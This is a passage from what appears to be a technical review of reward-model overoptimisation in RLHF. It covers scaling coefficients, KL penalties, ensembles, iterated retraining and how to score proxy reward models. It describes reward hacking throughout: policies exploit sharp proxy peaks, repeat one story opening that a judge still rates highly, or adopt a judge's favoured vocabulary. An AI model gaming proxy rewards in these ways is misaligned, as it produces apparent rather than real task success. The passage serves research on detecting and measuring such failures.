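The settings within a method matter too. Besides n, soft best-of-n has a setting that controls how strongly it favours high-scoring responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on the method's performance in which the best value of that setting depends on n if the proxy is imperfect. With a perfect proxy, ordinary best-of-n would be better.

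A change to the training algorithm can even remove the decline. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. In the ordinary run, the true reward collapsed as the gradient norm rose. The gradient norm is roughly how strongly the objective responds to small changes in the policy's weights. With a penalty on the gradient norm, the true reward did not collapse and ended higher. Both runs used the same judge, so the judge alone can't account for the decline.

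Their explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where small changes to a response greatly change its proxy score. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, but text is made of discrete tokens. The proof also doesn't cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

Still, the order of the proxies may stay the same when the method changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, beta fell with proxy size under both methods, so large proxies ranked above small ones under both. But the sizes spanned a factor of 1,000, which makes this an easy test. Agreement on closely matched proxies would be more useful to a developer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* plots five proxies of equal size under both methods, but doesn't report whether their order is the same.

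### Policy size

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

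This pattern means that alpha and beta can change with policy size even when the proxy stays the same. Suppose that a best-of-n curve peaks at 0.80 with the smaller policy and at 0.60 with the larger one, both at a distance of 2 (made-up numbers). Alpha then falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and beta falls from 0.20 to 0.15. On Gao and colleagues' reading of beta, the proxy is more robust with the larger policy, although the peak is at the same distance. With the logarithmic formula, too, lowering a curve without moving its peak shrinks both coefficients by the same factor. Peak location is therefore a better candidate than beta for a score that doesn't depend on policy size.

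Gao and colleagues offer one hypothesis for the stable peak. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy may be a better prior updated on the same evidence.

However, two sizes can't establish a trend. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which low-capacity policies did not exploit a flawed reward but more capable ones did. A threshold like that could lie well above 6 billion parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) nevertheless cites the result as one reason for using a policy of 410 million parameters, about a third the size of the smallest that Gao and colleagues tested. Raychev and colleagues have since varied policy size with generative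 judges. Rafailov and colleagues' methods can't separate the effect of the policy's size from that of the proxy's.

Lambert lists bigger policies among the remedies for overoptimisation because they can raise the reward while staying at a smaller KL. This need not conflict with true reward peaking at the same KL distance for policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less in the same number of steps, so it would look more robust at equal steps even if both policies peaked at the same distance.

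### The KL penalty

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, with several values of lambda. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same for every lambda tested. A larger lambda only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. If this holds generally, researchers can compare peak locations from runs with different penalties, provided each run gets past its peak.

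The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so it would stretch the gold curve to the right if the curve were plotted against proxy score. The curve depends on the set-up whichever axis is used. The KL axis hides the effect of the penalty but exaggerates the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the proxy-score axis does the opposite.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training algorithm. They mostly used the default settings of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they don't know why. An algorithm without such a limit might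 produce a different curve even with lambda set to zero.

Lambert contradicts the early-stopping result from Gao and colleagues' runs, where the gold reward at a given KL didn't depend on the KL penalty. He writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. Different hyperparameters could explain the disagreement. So could the KL range, because a strong penalty keeps the policy from reaching the distances where a difference might appear.

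The results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* are more consistent with the penalty acting as early stopping. With a single proxy and a quarter of the labels reversed, a penalty weight (lambda) of 0.2 eliminated the decline in gold reward but also considerably lowered its final value. A penalty that stops the policy before it reaches its peak gold reward would have this effect.

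Gao and colleagues varied only the strength of the penalty, and always measured the penalty from the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, which periodically replace the penalty's reference model with the current policy, so the policy can keep moving without an ever-growing penalty. They report that resets led to flatter regions in which the proxy was more accurate, and to better results on a summarisation task. The early-stopping result may therefore hold only for a fixed reference.

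Comparing proxies at the same lambda is a separate problem, because lambda's effect depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the ideal penalised policy reaches a distance of 0.71σ/lambda (own derivation, from the weighting e^(proxy score / lambda)). If one proxy's scores are twice as spread out as another's, its policy moves twice as far at the same lambda, to four times the KL. That proxy could then end with a lower gold reward only because its policy moved further. Rescaling the scores after training, as Gao and colleagues do, wouldn't correct this. They avoid the problem in their other experiments by setting lambda to zero.

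### Combining several proxies

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in 2023 by combining five proxies that differed only in random seed. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a multiple of the variance between the five

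The second and third rules are conservative, because they mark a response down when the proxies disagree about it.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were reversed. Gold reward did not decline under either conservative rule up to n = 12,500, but it did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

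In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a lambda of 0.01, eliminated the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong. With the small penalty and noisy labels, the ensembles' performance stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

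The benefit of an ensemble depended on the optimiser. The next table shows how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's final responses to a single proxy's, with a quarter of the labels reversed:

| Size of each proxy | Combination rule | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Average | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Average minus variance | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Average | 72.3% | 56.2% |
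| 1.3 billion | Average minus variance | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The win rates for reinforcement learning vary by about three points between the single comparison proxies. Despite this variation, averaging the largest proxies was almost as good as the conservative rule under best-of-n, and seems to have been clearly worse under reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies, averaging made no clear difference to reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) takes the success of ensembles under both methods as a sign that part of the failure comes from quirks of the individual evaluator. That seems right, but the table shows that the optimiser affects how much those quirks matter.

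These figures describe final performance, so they don't directly show whether an ensemble raises the peak or softens the decline. The best-of-n formula suggests that it does both. Suppose a single proxy has an alpha of 0.80 and a beta of 0.20. Its gold reward peaks at 0.80 at a distance of 2 and falls to 0.64 by n = 12,500. An ensemble with the same alpha and a final reward 75% higher would have a beta of 0.14 and a peak of 1.12 at a distance of 2.8. The peak would be 39% higher, roughly half the percentage gain in final reward, and the decline would start too late for the experiment to detect.

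Averaging and caution probably affect different parts of the curve. Averaging cancels errors that the proxies don't share, which makes the combined proxy more accurate from the start. If the gold reward and each proxy's error both have a variance of 1, and the proxies share half of the error variance, a single proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with the gold reward. An average of five has a correlation of 0.79, and an average of infinitely many has 0.82. In the idealised model where alpha is 1.41 times the correlation, averaging five proxies raises alpha from 1.00 to 1.12.

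The conservative rules target errors that grow with distance, so they should mainly lower beta. When the policy optimised the plain average, the variance between the proxies rose to about two and a half times its starting value with noisy labels, and almost tripled with clean ones. When the reward included a variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. No one has tested this division by fitting alpha and beta to ensembles. It also applies only to errors that the proxies don't share. If all five overrate long answers, they agree, and none of the rules helps.

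Wolf and colleagues later combined proxies from successive rounds of training instead of from different seeds. With Pythia proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the latest proxy alone, and averaging the proxies' weights did about as well. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they approached the performance of a single proxy trained on all the data. Since an ensemble's benefit depends on the size of its members, any report of an ensemble's score should state the combination rule and each member's size.

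### Retraining the proxy in rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new proxy and optimise again. Gao and colleagues' predicted benefit of beta d log k follows from the logarithmic formula. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, the gain in one round is

(d/k) × (alpha − beta log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k and expanding the logarithm gives the total:

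d(alpha − beta log d) + beta d log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. The derivation assumes that alpha and beta are the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to the total distance.

The made-up curve with a peak of 1.00 at a distance of 3 gives these predictions:

| Rounds | Gold reward at a distance of 3 | Peak location | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
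| 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 6 | 36 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 9 | 81 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 12 | 144 | 4.00 |

Under the two assumptions, k rounds multiply both the location and the height of the peak by k. Yet a fit to the combined curve would give the same beta, and alpha would rise by beta log k. A developer who judged robustness by beta would therefore see no benefit from retraining. With the quadratic formula, the peak would change in the same way, but alpha would stay the same and beta would be divided by k. The coefficient that appears to improve therefore depends on the formula.

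In the earlier model of a normal distribution that shifts without changing its spread, the distances from successive rounds add up if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. If the rounds push at right angles to each other, their KL values add instead. Four rounds of distance 3 would then end at a distance of 6 (36 nats) instead of 12 (144 nats). Successive rounds probably push in somewhat different directions, because each new proxy corrects some of the old one's errors.

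Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with simulated preferences. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small penalty. Most results cover eight random seeds. They compared several ways of reusing earlier data and of choosing the policy that starts each round.

Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances with every method of reusing the data, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

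Shrinking gains are consistent with the log k prediction. At a fixed total distance, the second round should add 0.69 beta d, the third 0.41 beta d and the fourth 0.29 beta d. The fourth gain is less than half the second, so it could easily look like a plateau.

The assumption of constant coefficients holds less well. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, so the later proxies were more robust than the earlier ones. Part of the reason is that when Wolf and colleagues pooled all the comparisons, the last proxy had four times as much data as the first. But performance also improved substantially when they trained each proxy only on its own round's comparisons. New data on the current policy's responses therefore seems to help even when the amount of data doesn't grow.

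The best method also doesn't match the situation the formula describes, because its policy restarted from the reference policy in every round and the distances didn't accumulate. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, KL accumulated but the results were much worse. With data sampled evenly from all rounds, policies that restarted improved every time, while those that continued overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after long optimisation.

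This suggests that a policy's history matters, whereas the formula treats every round as a fresh start. But it isn't a fair test of the log k term. Gao and colleagues' calculation divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, each of which can stop before the proxy becomes misleading. Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same long training run, which took the first policy well past its peak. Even under the formula, repeating rounds of that length would produce little gain or a loss. A direct test would stop each round near its peak, continue with a new proxy, and fit alpha and beta separately in every round.

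### Conditions to fix and report

Two proxies' scores are comparable only if everything else in the experiment is the same. At a minimum, a published score needs these details:

- **Optimiser:** the method, the largest n or the number of training steps, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the limit on each update.
- **Penalty:** lambda, the spread of the proxy's scores, and whether the penalty's reference model is fixed or reset.
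- **Policy:** its size, its training before optimisation and its initial gold reward.
- **Proxy:** whether it is a single model or an ensemble, and the combination rule for an ensemble.
- **Rounds:** how many there were, which data each proxy learned from, and whether the policy restarted or continued.
- **KL:** the estimator, and whether the figures are per response or per token.

The last item can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. For reinforcement learning, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* estimates KL as the average of half the squared log-probability ratio, which is accurate only for small changes. If the log ratios are normally distributed, as they are for a pure shift, the estimate equals KL + KL²/2. For a true KL of 10 nats, this gives 60 when applied to whole responses, but 10.25 when applied to each of 200 tokens and summed. The paper's formula can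 be read either way, so comparing its distances with those of Gao and colleagues would be unsafe.

Researchers who want to attribute a score to the proxy also have to vary the set-up. A modest test would measure every proxy under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, with two policy sizes for each. Peak location is the most promising score to test across policy sizes, while peak height and the measured decline are easier to compare across optimisers because they don't require a common unit of distance. If the proxies rank in the same order in all four combinations, the score probably reflects the proxies. If the ranking changes, developers should measure the curve with the policy and training method they will use.

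## Testing whether the scores rank proxies usefully

Peak height, peak location and average gold reward can each be used to rank proxies. A developer needs to know whether repeating the experiment would give the same ranking, and whether the ranking holds for optimisation that the experiment didn't cover. No published study appears to have tested alpha and beta in this way, but three studies come close enough to show what such a test would involve and how it could go wrong.

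### Four tests for a score

A useful score has to be repeatable, but what to repeat depends on the decision being made. A developer comparing two ways of training a reward model should train several models each way, using different random seeds, because any single model may be unusually good or bad. If the developer is instead choosing between two finished reward models, the effect of each model's training seed is part of what the score measures, and the noise comes only from the prompts, the sampled responses and, in reinforcement learning, the policy's own seed.

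If two proxies' true scores differ by one standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement, measuring each proxy once ranks them correctly 76% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each raises this to 92%, and averaging eight raises it to 98% (own calculation, assuming normal noise).

The score should also rank the proxies in the same order under another optimiser or another gold standard. Three proxies are too few to show this convincingly, because they would come out in the same order by chance one time in six. With five, the chance is one in 120. The proxies should also be closely matched.

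The score should also predict what happens under more optimisation than was used in the fit. An experimenter might fit curves up to n = 100 and predict the order of the proxies at n = 10,000. The prediction has to be more accurate than simply assuming that the order at n = 100 will last. That assumption fails for pairs like the earlier made-up proxies A and B, whose curves cross at a distance of 2.5. If the fitted scores don't predict such crossings, the formula is no more useful for ranking proxies than the last measured point.

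Finally, the score should add information beyond held-out accuracy. In a made-up example with 14 reward models, final gold reward correlates with accuracy at 0.7 and with the curve's score at 0.8, while accuracy and the score correlate with each other at 0.85. Accuracy alone accounts for 49% of the variation in gold reward, and accuracy and the score together account for 64%. With only 14 models, even this large an improvement just misses the usual 5% significance level.

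The information also has to be useful enough to justify the compute needed to get it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run for every reward model prohibitively expensive, and predict the results from cheaper tasks instead. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with small models, four rounds of training took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each seed and configuration, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 hours more.

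### A score based on two fitted curves

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring reward models by a fitted curve. The researchers studied 14 openly available reward models for mathematical reasoning. For each of 500 high-school problems, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The two gold standards were the reward model that had performed best at n = 64 and the correctness of the selected answer.

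They then fitted the quadratic formula to the gold rewards and, separately, to the proxy's own rewards, and defined

degree of overoptimisation = area between the two fitted curves / area under the fitted gold curve.

Both areas run from zero to the largest distance, about 2.43. A score of zero means the two rewards rise together. Kim and colleagues write this score as gamma, but it is unrelated to the exponent in the power law discussed earlier. The score is calculated from the fitted curves rather than the measured points, although it doesn't use alpha or beta separately. One of the two fits is also doubtful, since Gao and colleagues found that the quadratic formula underestimates proxy scores at large distances.

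Despite its name, the degree of overoptimisation doesn't measure decline in the gold reward. Suppose two proxy rewards both rise by 1.41 per unit of distance. Under the first, the gold reward rises linearly by 0.71 per unit and reaches 1.73 at n = 1,024. Under the second, with an alpha of 1.40 and a beta of 0.425, the gold reward peaks at 1.15 and falls to 0.89 by n = 1,024. Both proxies have a degree of overoptimisation of 0.99 (own calculation).

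When the proxies' own curves coincide and lie above the gold curves, the degree depends only on the average gold reward over the measured range, so it ranks proxies exactly as that average does. The average is a sensible score, but a researcher can calculate it without the proxy's curve.

Kim and colleagues found that a lower degree was associated with better best-of-64 results, both on the same 500 problems and on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, and with better results after PPO, where r² was above 0.7. The association on the same 500 problems follows partly from how the degree is calculated, because when the gold reward is correctness, the best-of-64 result on those problems is itself a point on the gold curve. The entrance exam and PPO are fairer tests, because the exam uses new prompts and PPO is a different optimiser. However, with 14 models, an r² of 0.7 has a 95%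 interval from about 0.3 to 0.9 (own calculation). It would also help to know whether the degree predicts PPO results better than best-of-64 accuracy alone, which needs a sixteenth as many solutions.

Measuring the degree took over 500,000 scorings for each reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore used it to find a cheaper benchmark that would rank the reward models in a similar order. They compared 16 designs, which differed in the correct ("chosen") and incorrect ("rejected") solutions that the reward model had to tell apart. These are five of them, with correctness as the gold reward:

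| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Reward model's score | r² with the degree, maths policy | r² with the degree, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 by a GPT-4 base model | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a random model | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from random models | Share of problems where the chosen one beats all 9 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
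| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Share of problems where every chosen one beats every rejected one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The public benchmark RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics, and that design was almost useless for predicting the degree. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate the two by length or style without checking the mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), from the same group, had also found that RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with the results of optimised policies, and recommended comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones.

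The best designs still measure accuracy, but they need only six to ten scored solutions per problem instead of 1,024. If a better choice of solutions makes accuracy agree this closely with the degree, the degree adds little information beyond accuracy. In the fourth test, a fitted score therefore has to beat a well-designed accuracy test as well as the standard one.

Kim and colleagues also tested their design on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted the results better than existing benchmarks did in both areas, but the linear relationship wasn't significant for safety. They attribute this to the language model that judged the responses.

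### Accuracy compared with policy regret

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a separate 2024 study with a similar title, uses measured points rather than a fitted curve. Its researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs of gold and proxy.

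They wanted to know how much a developer loses by optimising for the proxy instead of the gold reward, a loss they call policy regret. They estimated it with the normalised drop ratio:

gold gain from optimising for the proxy / gold gain from optimising for the gold model.

Both policies use the same training settings. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold model. The ratio describes only the end of optimisation, so a proxy that has passed its peak and one that hasn't reached it can get the same value.

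Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean that the two measures give the same order. A score from a fitted curve would have to improve on these figures. Both figures come from 90 pairs built from only ten reward models, so they are less certain than if the pairs were independent.

A second experiment, which used the same reward models with various KL penalties, gives a rough idea of that uncertainty. Without a penalty (lambda = 0), the rank correlation under PPO was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, which also had no penalty. It rose to 0.67 at a lambda of 0.05 and was 0.63 at 0.10. The researchers suggest that a moderate penalty keeps PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. But the two results without a penalty differ by 0.13, about two-thirds of the 0.19 improvement attributed to the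 penalty.

Giving the reward models five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.68 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.69 under PPO. Accuracy was much worse at separating similar reward models, which is the case where a developer most needs a better score. Its correlation with the ratio was significantly lower when the reward models differed in their amount of training data instead of their size, possibly because these models were so alike.

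The study also shows that a decline in gold reward can depend on the gold standard. Gold reward barely fell under any of the proxies when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them when 15% of the gold model's training labels were reversed, even though many pairs in the two groups had similar accuracy. A beta fitted to one set of curves would therefore be of little use for predicting the other. The second test depends on whether the order of the proxies also changed, which these plots don't show.

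### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Raychev and colleagues provide the most recent evidence that ranking proxies by accuracy can favour the wrong one. Their proxies are generative reward models, which are language models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They then used this judge to label about 21,800 other pairs, on which they trained proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

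The experiment compared two kinds of judge at each size. The answer-only judge learned by imitation to output the gold verdict directly. The reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judge did.

The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. In this method the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from that choice. The gold judge rated a snapshot of the policy every ten steps, for about 460 steps. In eight settings, the two kinds of judge had the same size and trained policies of the same size:

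| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only peak minus reasoning peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led to the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, and the interval for their lead is wholly above zero in five. The lead averaged 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with answer-only judges also lost an average of only 60 points between their peak and their last snapshot, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. These averages may understate the decline, because some runs peaked at their last recorded snapshot.

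The eight settings contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Four of them use 4-billion-parameter judges, so the experiment compares only five sizes of judge. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The two kinds of judge differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason, so the results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

A comparison within one training run avoids that last problem. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 300 was more accurate than the version from step 250 (82.3% against 79.2%) but trained a worse policy. This result again comes from a single run.

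Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The researchers summarised the 16 runs with a formula in which the average rating of a run's five best snapshots rises by a fixed amount with each doubling in size:

| Kind of judge | Gain per doubling of policy size (Elo) | Gain per doubling of judge size (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
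| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients fitted to 16 runs, and nobody has tested it on new sizes. It also does not capture some exceptions. For example, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

Under reasoning judges, larger policies peaked after fewer training steps. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. The results could still agree if larger policies moved further in KL with each step, although Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less.

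The KL record could have shown whether alpha and beta would have identified the better judges, but it is unusable. For at least some runs, the researchers' software smoothed the KL values before saving them, and some saved values are negative. Raychev and colleagues can't fully reconstruct the processing, so they decline to draw conclusions about a safe distance or to rely on their earlier curve fits. The study still supports judging proxies by optimisation results instead of static accuracy.

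Another concern is that the gold judge is an answer-only model from the same family as the proxies. As a check, the researchers used a different model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best snapshots in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which the researchers call inconclusive.

The check is more informative about the size of the advantage than about its direction. The peak gaps in these two settings imply that the gold judge would prefer the answer-only stories about 68% of the time with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with 14-billion-parameter ones (own calculation). The second model preferred them 42.5% and 62.5% of the time, and the implied rates are above the 95% intervals for both figures. Selecting each run's highest-rated snapshot may have inflated the gaps, and the second model used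 different criteria. Still, much of the advantage seems to be specific to the gold judge.

### Objections to scoring proxies by their curves

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the gap between proxy and gold reward changes with the proxy's units and zero point, and recommends reporting the two rewards separately. Doubling every proxy score would raise the degree of overoptimisation in the made-up example from 0.99 to 2.98, although best-of-n would still select the same responses. The gold curve doesn't have this problem, because the proxy's scores appear on neither axis. A researcher who uses a gap score has to put both rewards on a common scale first and explain how they did so.

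A more general complaint is that every point on a gold curve is an average. Wolf and colleagues argue that averages miss differences between proxy and gold among the highest rewards, which influence the policy most. They propose comparing the whole distributions of rewards. They rescale the proxy and gold rewards to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the average similarity of two proxy rewards, plus that of two gold rewards, minus twice the average similarity of a proxy reward and a gold reward. Two rewards count as similar if they are close in value. The result is zero, apart from sampling error, if the distributions are identical.

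In their experiment, the discrepancy fell initially but rose again at high KL in every round of training, fastest in the first round. It served as a warning in later rounds, when the average scores had moved closer together.

The discrepancy can't replace the gold curve, because it doesn't depend on which response received which reward. If proxy and gold rewards are both normally distributed, rescaling makes their distributions identical, and the discrepancy is zero even if the proxy ranks the responses in reverse order. A simpler way to examine the top of the range is to plot the average gold reward of the 10% of responses with the highest proxy scores at each distance.

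Other failures don't show up in any distribution of gold rewards. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. *CriticHack* reports a similar weakness in a visual reward model. The model scores a randomly chosen successful robot execution above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time, but this drops to 54% when the failure is opening the wrong drawer. Researchers should therefore accompany a gold curve with separate curves for specific failures they already know to look for.

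The most practical objection is that a developer who had the gold reward would optimise for it directly and wouldn't need a score for the proxy, so the curve can't be used to monitor ordinary training. It can still help to compare methods of training reward models on tasks with checkable answers, or to validate a benchmark that takes little compute, as Kim and colleagues do. Whether the ranking carries over to tasks without a gold reward is harder to establish because of the limits of synthetic gold models.

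A developer can partly fill the gap with a small number of human comparisons, without measuring a whole curve. People compare responses from the policy at the planned stopping distance with responses from an earlier snapshot. With 625 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a preference of 55% to 45% (own calculation). If people prefer the earlier snapshot, true reward has probably passed its peak.

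*CriticHack* describes a check done before any training. The researchers sort the initial policy's executions by outcome and compare each outcome's average proxy reward with that of the executions it could replace. An outcome that scores higher should become more common, because optimisation with a KL penalty gives high-scoring executions more weight. In a stacking task, the check correctly predicted which of three block arrangements the policy would learn to exploit. In that arrangement, stacks with the wrong object rose from 20% to 69%. The check's predictions held in all nine studies where the researchers tried it. However, someone must label the outcomes, and the check can't reveal failures that the initial policy never produces.

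Publishing a robustness score also gives developers a reason to optimise for it. Kim and colleagues saw a hint of this problem when comparing benchmark designs. One design had an r² close to 0.9 with the degree of overoptimisation but predicted PPO results with an r² of only 0.74, while another predicted them with an r² above 0.83. Citing Goodhart's law, they advise using the degree as a tool and not as the goal. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with 14 reward models (own estimate), but the advice is still sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, without making the system more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

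Choosing the proxy with the highest score can inflate that score even when nobody tries to exploit it, just as choosing a run's best snapshot inflates the snapshot's rating. Among 20 equally good proxies, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. Measuring the chosen proxy again, on new prompts and preferably with another gold standard, corrects for this.

### A template for reporting a curve

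A reader can't judge a score without knowing how much of the curve the researchers measured. The third column of this template describes an imaginary best-of-n experiment:

| Item | What to state | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Proxy, policy, optimiser and other conditions from the previous section; gold standard and unit of gold reward | One 1B proxy; 2B policy; best-of-n; 30B gold model from another family; rewards in gold standard deviations |
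| Range of distance | Smallest and largest distance, unit of KL and method of estimating it | 0 to 2.83 in nats, from the best-of-n formula (n = 1 to 8,192) |
| Points past the peak | Their number, and the measured gold reward near one and a half times the peak distance, divided by the peak height | 7 of 14 points; 0.74 |
| Interval for each score | 95% intervals, and which sources of variation they include | Location 1.80 (1.62 to 2.05); height 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88); average gold reward over the range 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66); prompts and four proxy seeds |
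| Rival forms | Error of each formula on held-out points at the largest distances | Quadratic 0.02; logarithmic 0.06; rise and plateau 0.09 |
| Full curve | Average gold and proxy rewards at every distance, with standard errors | Data file with all 14 points for each seed |

If the peak lies beyond the measured range, the entry for its location should be a lower limit, and the entry for points past the peak should be zero.

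The KL distances in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* may be in neither nats nor bits. The paper gives the usual best-of-n formula but reports using logarithms to base 2. If the researchers changed only the logarithm and not the formula's second term, the KL at n = 1,280 comes out at 9.3, whereas the correct value is 6.2 nats or 8.9 bits. Readers can recalculate the distances because the paper also reports n.

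The full curve is the most valuable item in the template because other researchers can use it to try a different formula or range. For best-of-n, it is even better to publish the proxy and gold scores of every response in the pool. Anyone could then recompute the curve at every n, resample the prompts and check whether two proxies keep their order, without generating new responses.
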